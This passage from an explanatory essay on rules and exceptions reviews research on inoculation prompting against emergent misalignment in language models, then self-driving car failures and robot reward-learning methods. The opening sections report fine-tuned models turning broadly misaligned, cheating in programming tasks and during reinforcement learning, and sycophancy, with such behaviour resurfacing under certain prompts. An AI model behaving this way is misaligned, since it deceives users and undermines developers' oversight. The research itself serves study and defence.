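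Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, which leaves less for the model to learn. Suppose the original model would give a certain answer 1% of the time without the instruction and 50% of the time with it. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it starts at 4.6 without the instruction and 0.7 with it. Training can therefore reduce the loss much less when the instruction is there.

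They tested this by changing what an instruction meant to the model. They first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well against Spanish as asking for Spanish directly, although the model had no reason to link Bob with Spanish before this training. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, and it is unclear why.

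Wichers and colleagues found further support when they measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of their settings, instructions that brought it out more strongly tended to inoculate better, with correlation coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. However, three instructions made a model very sycophantic but inoculated poorly against sycophancy. In the programming task, some instructions inoculated the Qwen model well even though none of them made the untrained model cheat. Small changes in wording also mattered, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

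Results also differ on what happens to the narrow behaviour. If the instruction taught the model to write insecure code only on request, the model should stop writing it when the instruction is removed. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models kept writing it, perhaps because the instruction accounted for the malice but not the particular flaws. Kaczér and colleagues used nearly the same instruction and found that the narrow behaviour weakened along with the broad misalignment. The method prevented broad misalignment less well in their 7-billion-parameter model than in their 32-billion-parameter one.

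### Where the behaviour comes back

Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculated model can still become misaligned under new instructions. They inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the "malicious, evil" sentence and then tried other system prompts. Even harmless ones, such as a request to be maximally truth-seeking, led to misaligned answers, while the original model and one fine-tuned on secure code answered normally. If inoculation only reduced learning, the inoculated model would have behaved like the original. It had instead learned the general lesson and applied it depending on the context.

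This supports a weaker version of the distinguishing-feature reading. The instruction does become a condition on the behaviour, but not the one the developers intended, which was that the model would misbehave only on request. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used examples that had led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler 31% of the time, and inoculated the model with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the inoculated models gave the name nearly every time with that instruction and almost never without it. But the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the name back in many cases. The results varied widely between training runs, and with a differently worded inoculation, the behaviour appeared only under instructions very close to that wording.

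Other researchers have found the same insensitivity to meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned an invented word as a marker for unsafe behaviour, and sentences that negated the word often still triggered the behaviour. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a prompt revives more of the behaviour when the model represents the prompt and the inoculation instruction more similarly, and this similarity predicts the effect better than the similarity of the texts. A sentence and its negation share a subject and most of their words, so it isn't surprising that a model would represent them similarly. Li and colleagues' account of nearby prompts therefore applies to inoculated models too.

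The teacher's request has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational set and confirmed that it answered ordinary questions normally. When they placed the questions inside a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

### Adding ordinary examples

Developers can also make the constant feature vary by adding good answers to other kinds of request. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

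A narrow lesson has limits on when it applies and on what it includes, and these examples taught the model only the first limit. A request for a Python string triggered the whole range of bad behaviour, on any subject. The same thing happened with a set of recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip, even though the prompt didn't ask for a recipe.

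Further training on good examples worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate for answers written as Python strings fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that format.

Inoculation may work better under the conditions of real training. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study at Anthropic in which inoculation reduced misalignment by 75 to 90% in a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. That model learned from its own answers and reasoned before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two conditions separately, using models trained with an inoculation instruction to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the inoculation instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on answers with their reasoning, compared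 with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. The reasoning may help because it states why the wrong answer is appropriate, as the teacher's request does for insecure code.

A mark on the training examples can also be less effective at containing a lesson if the model has already been fine-tuned. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines how far a behaviour learned under one opening instruction spreads to conversations without it. Lessons spread more when the model's default behaviour had been fine-tuned earlier, even on a different lesson. The earlier fine-tuning also made the model's representations of the two contexts more similar. Training the model on unrelated web text to respond alike in both contexts had the same effect on later lessons. A developer who relies on an instruction to contain a behaviour would therefore need to test it again after each round of training, using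 both ordinary questions and ones that resemble the training examples.

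## Self-driving cars and unusual road users

Researchers chose most of the exceptions described so far, but self-driving cars encounter unplanned ones on public roads. When a car handles one badly, investigators sometimes reconstruct what its software did. The three failures below are documented well enough to identify the rule the car followed. It is harder to establish whether the car had the information to do better, because the companies publish little about how their software works.

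### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

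The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It predicted where an object would go from the object's class and its tracking history, the record of where the object had been. The classes were vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and "other". The system assigned a typical goal to most classes, so it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

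Whenever the system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's tracking history and started again from a single position, which isn't enough to tell whether something is moving sideways. The table shows how this affected the system's predictions about the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
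| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

None of these predictions was that she would cross the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so, and it recognised an emergency.

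Even if the system had classified her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It gave pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could sometimes predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalkers, and gave this as a reason the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

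The default rule was that things on a road move as their kind usually does. The exception was a person crossing where people are not supposed to cross, and her sideways movement set her apart. We can call this movement an untracked feature, as with the sorting machine, but that is an inference and the term does not fit perfectly. The sensors measured each of her positions, but the path-prediction software kept losing that information.

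It was not a constant feature, because jaywalkers were common. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars drove themselves, and Uber trained them to watch for this. So the company knew about the exception and relied on the operator to handle it. Engineers also seem to have written the rule about goals into the design, as McCarthy and Reiter wrote their rules about birds, rather than having the system learn it from examples.

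### The brakes and the operator

Because of the wrong predictions, the car did not brake while it still had room to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within these limits. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash and about 47 metres away at 2.5 seconds, so a correct prediction at either moment could have prevented the crash. At 1.2 seconds, it was only about 22 metres away.

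The system's response to an emergency then made things worse. It first suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked that the hazard was real. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

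The one-second pause was another default rule, which treated a sudden hazard as a probable false alarm. That may be right most of the time, and the wait is then harmless, but when the hazard is real, that second can be all the time the car has to react.

The car came with Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

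The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's risk assessment and its weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

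An attentive operator, Volvo's automatic braking or a better prediction would each probably have saved her. The software failed because it kept changing how it classified her, but that failure led to her death only because of decisions that had left no working backup.

### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling ahead of it. According to a company statement quoted in CDLLife's *Waymo issues recall after two self-driving cars hit the same towed pickup* (2024), the pickup was facing backwards and being towed improperly. It was also at an angle to the direction of travel. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

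Waymo (2024) attributed the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which led its cars to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. A vehicle normally moves straight forwards or backwards, so its orientation is good evidence of where it will be a second later. Suppose a tow truck pulls a pickup at 10 metres per second, with the pickup turned 20 degrees from the direction of travel. A prediction based on the pickup's orientation would place it 3.4 metres to one side after a second, nearly the width of a lane. A car behind would then predict that the lane would be clear, although the pickup would still be straight ahead.

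The numbers are invented, and Waymo's cars may have gone wrong in some other way. But the default rule was presumably that a vehicle moves in the direction it faces, and a towed vehicle was the exception.

The distinguishing feature is harder to classify. If it is the pickup's actual movement, it was probably an outweighed feature, since the cars could measure that movement for as long as they followed the pickup but apparently gave more weight to its orientation. If it is the tow itself, it may have been untracked, because the software may have had no way to represent two vehicles moving as one. Waymo's short explanation fits both readings.

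The second collision is little evidence of how often such errors happen, because the two cars presumably had the same software and so made the same mistake, whereas two human drivers who hit the same truck would have made separate ones. The second collision does show how quickly a fleet can repeat an error.

Waymo began sending a fix to its cars on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and filed a recall in February 2024. No car had to visit a garage. In a statement quoted in Highways News' *Waymo issues driverless recall after double collision with lorry*, the company said it was using the notice to tell the public about a software update it was already installing.

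### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas and other American states must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, given that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

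Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had for some time followed a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, without this problem. In mid-September, most of the fleet received an update that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was yielding to a school bus, its software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and it drove on to get out of the way.

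The default rule was to keep out of the way of buses, and the exception was a bus picking up or dropping off children, distinguished by its lights and stop arm. The cars must have represented this feature in some form, because they were stopping for it. Waymo described the fix as preventing the car from prioritizing moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. This makes it an outweighed feature, a classification that needs less inference here than in Tempe or Phoenix because it closely follows Waymo's own description. As with birds and penguins, the more specific rule should have taken priority.

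### Violations after the fix

Waymo installed the fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

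Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school, but the company declined. The violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports a total of 23 in Austin by late January and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. If the Atlanta violations did begin in May, the September update can't explain all of them, so the fault Waymo identified was probably not the only one.

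A later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. The preliminary findings are in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

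This is close to what Armstrong recommended. The car detected a possible exception, waited, and asked the right question, but received the wrong answer. The November fix would not have helped, because the car had not ignored the bus's signals in favour of the rule about priority vehicles. It is less clear why the car needed to ask. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the school district met in December to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests, but does not establish, that the cars had trouble recognising some of the signals.

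On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations happened after Waymo said every affected car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Those eight months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. The cars may well have improved by then, but the first fix did not end the violations. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026, which could last until early 2027, based on the estimate in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

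### What a software update can repair

A company can correct thousands of cars within days of discovering an exception, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. A large fleet also encounters rare cases much sooner than one driver does. If an exception comes up once in 10 million miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet it about every five weeks, while someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once in a thousand years.

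Engineers can fix an exception only after a car has met it or one of them has thought of it. Nobody can list everything that might interfere with a rule about traffic, which is an instance of McCarthy's qualification problem. A fix that covers only the last incident therefore doesn't address the other exceptions.

Uber's changes after the Tempe crash included both narrow and broad repairs. One narrow repair made crossing away from a crosswalk a possible goal for pedestrians, which helps with jaywalkers. A broader one made the system keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. That should help with anything that crosses a road and is hard to classify, such as someone pushing a shopping cart, even if no engineer has thought of it. Uber also removed the one-second pause and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision, which should help regardless of what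 caused the emergency.

Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, correctly predicted her path, and braked in time. But Uber ran the simulation itself, using the crash that had prompted the changes, so the result is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians. When Uber resumed testing on public roads, it limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

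An update can also break a rule that worked before. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles became a problem only when engineers changed a separate part of the software that predicts what other road users intend. Tests of every later version therefore have to include exceptions that the cars once handled correctly. The school bus cases also show that a fix can address one cause of a behaviour while other causes remain.

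### Single incidents and crash rates

A well-documented incident can show how a system fails, but not how often, and it is hard to tell from one incident whether a human driver would have done better. In January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. Blad reports that Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But a careful driver might already have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are supposed to behave in such places.

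Crash rates over many miles give a better comparison. A detailed 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, written mainly by Waymo's own researchers, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human benchmarks for eleven groups of crashes. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes that caused injuries were also significantly less frequent. An earlier comparison, covering 7.1 million miles, found an 80% lower rate of crashes with reported injuries and a 55% lower rate of crashes reported to police.

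The evidence from insurance claims is similar. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were nearly as large compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo took part in this study too, along with the insurer Swiss Re, but third-party claims depend less on a company's own reporting.

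These results make it unlikely that Waymo's cars mishandle unusual cases often enough to crash more than human drivers overall. They don't apply to Uber's 2018 test car, which had a different system and a person responsible for supervising it. They also provide little evidence about the rarest crashes. Suppose human drivers cause a certain kind of crash once in 100 million miles. A fleet with the same crash rate would still have about a 57% chance of driving 56.7 million miles without one.

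None of the school bus violations led to a collision, so they would not affect these crash rates and have to be judged separately. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars were better around school buses than human drivers. He noted that human drivers in Austin had once committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. But the city has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group encountered.

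## Robots that meet ground missing from their training

The Waymo car in Austin that sent a query about a school bus's signals had at least detected a possible exception. Most of the systems described so far gave no such warning. Researchers have tried to add one, mainly to robots that learn a reward from people.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She writes a reward that works well on the maps of grass and dirt she has in mind, but the robot then meets lava. Because she never thought about lava, her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive straight into it.

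Their solution is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It is good evidence about grass, because a bad choice would have made the robot behave badly on her maps. It is no evidence about lava. The robot works out how probable each candidate for the true reward is:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| w | A candidate for the true reward, with one weight per feature |
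| w̃ | The weights the designer wrote |
| M̃ | The training environment she had in mind |
| P(w) | How plausible the candidate is before the robot sees w̃ |
| φ̃ | How much of each feature the robot meets, on average, when it follows w̃ in M̃ |
| w·φ̃ | How good that behaviour is if w is the true reward |
| β | How good the designer is at choosing rewards, where 0 means she picks at random |
| Z̃(w) | The total of exp(β w·φ̃) over all the rewards she could have written |

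The fraction is the probability that a designer who wants w would write w̃. Dividing by Z̃(w) stops a candidate from gaining probability just because it assigns high reward to all behaviour.

Suppose she could have written only two rewards. Under the one she chose, the robot crosses one grass cell, and under the other it takes an otherwise similar route across five. Let β be 1. If each grass cell is really worth −1, the probability of her choice is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁵), or about 98%. If each is worth +1, the probability is about 2%. The robot can therefore be fairly sure that she dislikes grass. But neither reward leads it across any lava, so lava's value doesn't affect the probability of her choice, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

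Lava is a constant feature here because it was absent throughout training. The robot would also disregard any weight the designer had given lava, because she never saw that weight affect anything. This discards some information if she had thought about lava without testing it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes what else the method takes as known, including the rewards she could have chosen and how the robot would have behaved under each. Few real robots come with a record of these rewards and behaviors.

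### Across the lava or around it

Suppose a robot loses 4 points on the short path to the target, which crosses lava, and 8 points on the path around the lava. The robot assigns equal probability to the lava being worth −10, 0 or +10 points.

| | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Worst case | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short path | −14 | −4 | 6 | −14 | −4 |
| Long path | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

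A robot that judges each path by its worst case goes around the lava, while one that judges by the average crosses it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning by the average is the same as planning with the average weight. The average weight for lava is 0 here, so the second robot treats lava as harmless even though it has inferred that lava's weight is unknown. If a robot has no feature for lava at all, the totals are −4 for crossing and −8 for going around, and it crosses under either method.

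The worst case depends on where we put zero. If we score each path by how much better it does than the short one, the short path scores 0 whatever the lava is worth, and the long path scores 6, −4 or −14. The long path now has the lower worst-case score, so the cautious robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the robot's average behaviour in training worked best. In our example, that subtracts the same amount from every total because training included no lava, so the robot again goes round the lava.

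They tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava. In another, it had two sensors that had always agreed in training, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported the target. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in these simple versions, and overall did substantially better than a robot that took the reward literally.

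In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numerical readings for each cell. The designer's reward came from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still avoided the lava, because lava produced unusual readings whose value the examples did not determine. So a robot can avoid lava without a lava feature, as long as something it represents varies with the lava.

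Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. A map has many lava cells, and the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one of them as the target.

### Corrections that no feature explains

A person beside the robot may see the lava even if the robot cannot represent it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studied what a robot arm can learn when someone pushes it off its planned path. Robots that learn from such corrections usually assume that one of their features explains the push. This robot also estimates whether that assumption is true.

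The estimate uses a number β, much like the one for the designer. It describes how closely a person's actions fit the robot's idea of what people want. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but this robot infers it from each push:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. The person can push in k directions, and λ is how much the robot assumes people mind the effort. If u takes much more effort than u*, the person was probably trying to change something other than those features.

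Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table, k is 2 and λ is 1. Someone pushes the arm 3 units down and 0.5 sideways. The gentlest push that changes the cup's height by the same amount is 3 units down, so β is 2 / (2 × 0.25), or 4. If the person pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways, β is 2 / (2 × 16), or about 0.06. The robot converts β into a probability that its features explain the push, and learns less from the push when that probability is lower.

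In one demonstration, a person kept turning a mug upright, but the robot had only the table feature. With β fixed, the robot interpreted the pushes as corrections about the table and began to move erratically. When it estimated β instead, it learned little from the pushes and moved smoothly.

The same method could help the sorting machine that had no feature for display cases. If the manager grabs its arm only at the displayed rube, no weights on colour, shape, surface and glow can explain the difference. The manager's correction supplies the missing information, although the machine can't yet tell what that information is.

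Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can mistake a missing feature for the person's clumsiness, or find some combination of its existing features that happens to fit the push. The second mistake becomes more likely as the robot gets more features. More corrections help, because each one might fit some combination while no single combination fits them all. They suggest that a robot working closely with someone could stop and ask, while one that gets only occasional corrections could ignore any it can't explain. Ignoring them prevents the robot from learning nonsense, but the sorting machine would then take the displayed rube as soon as the manager let go.

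### Teaching a missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had the robot ask for lessons when β fell below a threshold. Suppose the robot carries coffee over a laptop and someone pushes its arm away, but it has no feature for the laptop. The person then moves the arm from directly above the laptop, where the missing feature is strong, to a place where it is weak. Bobu and colleagues call this movement a feature trace.

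A trace contains a lot of information because its points are in order. Any earlier point should have more of the feature than any later one, so a trace of 39 points provides 39 × 38 / 2, or 741, comparisons. Ten such traces provide 7,410, plus 90 from the assumption that all traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value. A small neural network learns a function φ that fits these comparisons, using

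P(s has more of the feature than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

The robot adds φ to its features with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to learn how much it matters.

In three tasks, this gave rewards closer to the true one than those from a standard method that learns the whole reward from demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more data. Twelve volunteers then taught features in a simulator. Their features were slightly worse than the researchers' own but still led to better rewards than the standard method did with expert demonstrations. All the volunteers had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who pushes a robot away on instinct might find it harder to say which feature prompted the push.

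The new feature is a concept learned from a few examples, so it can go wrong in the same way as any other. When the network received both the arm's position and its orientation, misleading correlations between them made training difficult, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. Features that switch on abruptly, such as whether something is inside a display case, may also be cumbersome to teach.

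*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn before they start work. The person teaches each feature separately and then demonstrates the task. But no correction prompts this teaching, so the person has to think of each feature in advance.

### Questions about careless demonstrations

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for gaps in the demonstrations a robot learns from. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care how close the coffee gets to the laptop or was just busy with the cup.

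The method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the cup tilts by 1, 2, 1 and 2 degrees, the person was probably controlling its angle. If the arm passes 10, 25, 40 and 55 centimetres from the laptop, the person probably wasn't controlling the distance. Because degrees and centimetres aren't comparable, the robot simulates many demonstrations to find how much each feature varies when someone is and isn't attending to it. A language model also estimates which features a person is likely to care about, so that the robot doesn't ask about all of them.

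The robot then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot learned significantly more accurate rewards with these questions than with random questions or with more demonstrations alone.

The method handles careless demonstrations better than it handles lava. A feature that was absent from every demonstration didn't vary at all, which normally indicates that the person was controlling it carefully. The simulations might correct this inference by showing that the feature could not have varied, but the robot would then rely on the language model's guess that lava matters. That guess may well be good. The sorting machine needed some basis for treating display cases as more important than scratches, and a language model could provide one.

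*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection when a person teaches a robot by choosing between two movements. It proposes correcting the robot's initial estimate of the reward for the features known to be in doubt, and directing the person's attention to those features during the comparisons.

### Two rules for cows and camels

A learner can also look for ambiguity by finding several rules that fit its training data and checking where they disagree. In Armstrong's description of concept extrapolation, this is the first half, and choosing among the rules is the second. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested such a method on images in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Suppose every training picture shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the background, and a single labelled picture of a cow on sand would show which is right.

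Training several networks separately doesn't produce both classifiers, because each network tends to pick up the same easy feature. Lee and colleagues instead trained one network with two outputs, called heads, and showed it unlabelled pictures of the kind it would meet later. Both heads had to classify the training pictures correctly, and training penalised the mutual information between their answers A and B on the unlabelled ones:

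I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, an animal head and a background head have a mutual information of 0. Two identical heads have 1 bit, and so do a head and its exact opposite, which disagree on every picture but use the same feature. The penalty therefore pushes the heads towards different features. The learner then gets labels for the pictures where the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets more of them right.

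They tested this on water birds and land birds, using training pictures that showed every bird on its usual background. Their method got 82.4% right on its worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for two separately trained networks. Using labels to pick the better of those two networks raised their score only to 36.0%. In another test, a single label was enough to choose the right head. The method did less well on a standard set of celebrity photographs, where it got 55% of the hardest group right, while a rival method reached 81% when the researchers could tune it on that group.

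The method also needs a fair number of unlabelled pictures in which the features disagree. If only 1% of the unlabelled pictures showed an animal on the wrong background, the correct pair of heads would have a mutual information of about 0.92 bits, so training would penalise them almost as heavily as two identical heads. With one displayed rube in a billion, the penalty would do practically nothing to favour the correct pair.

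Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published a benchmark for the same problem. In his AXRP interview, he describes pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad". A system should notice when the words and faces stop matching and produce one candidate reward based on the words and another based on the faces. The benchmark defines the task but is not evidence that a system can do it with a more complicated reward. Armstrong strongly believes that a system with a good model of the world would find the reward we want among its simplest candidates, though he says he hasn't proved it.

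If nobody can choose between the candidates, he suggests pursuing a cautious mixture, such as log R₁ + log R₂. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources, R₁ rewards it for making people happy, and R₂ rewards it for making videos of happy people. Each unit produces either 1 point of R₁ or 10 points of R₂. If the AI maximizes the sum of the two rewards, it makes only videos. If it maximizes the sum of their logarithms, it spends 50 units on making people happy and 50 on worthless videos, because the total falls without limit as either reward approaches zero.

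This works less well for the displayed rube. With both candidates weighted equally, taking it scores log(10⁹ + 1) + log(10⁹ − 1), and leaving it scores 2 log 10⁹. Leaving it scores higher by about 10⁻¹⁸, so almost any other consideration could reverse the choice.

### Unfamiliar things that look familiar

Having the system flag any input unlike those in its training may be harder than it seems. Most methods for this use a trained classifier and measure either how far an input's internal features are from those of the training examples or how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measurement shows whether the input is unfamiliar.

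A network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. A standard distance measure rated a random dog picture as stranger than a random picture from the familiar classes 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Whatever makes a dog different was largely an untracked feature, in the sense used for the sorting machine.

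A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that a photograph is unfamiliar. The classifier can be unsure how to label a familiar kind of photograph that contains several objects, and an unfamiliar kind can fit a single label very well. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they set the threshold for accepting a picture so that the networks accepted 95% of the familiar ones, the networks also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

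Some obvious remedies have drawbacks. Training a network to be uncertain about a set of strange pictures helped it detect most other kinds of strange picture, but made it more than 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar ones. Adding an "anything else" category worked only for things similar to the category's examples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Methods that measure uncertainty about the network's parameters get worse at detecting new cases as the network is trained on more familiar data, because that uncertainty shrinks whether or not the data include anything like the new case.

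Performance improves slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues estimate that, on a difficult test, any method based on even a very large model's features would still have an error of over 5%. That claim seems too strong, since they measured the limit with a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might separate pictures that a linear one could not. Their main argument, which doesn't depend on this figure, is that learning to tell cats from trucks doesn't require a classifier to keep the information that would reveal a dog.

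In the lava experiment, too, the raw readings for lava were unusual, but the classifier reduced them to dirt, grass or target before the robot assigned them a value. Designers who want a robot to notice strange ground should therefore let it check the raw readings before classifying them.

### Putting the question to a person

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is cautiously optimistic that an advanced AI could form several hypotheses and detect when they conflict. He is much less sure what should happen next. If two rules for classifying images disagree, we can print out the pictures they disagree on and ask someone to label them. But the concepts that conflict in an advanced AI might be abstract and inscrutable, and he doesn't know how to write a program that turns the conflict into a question.

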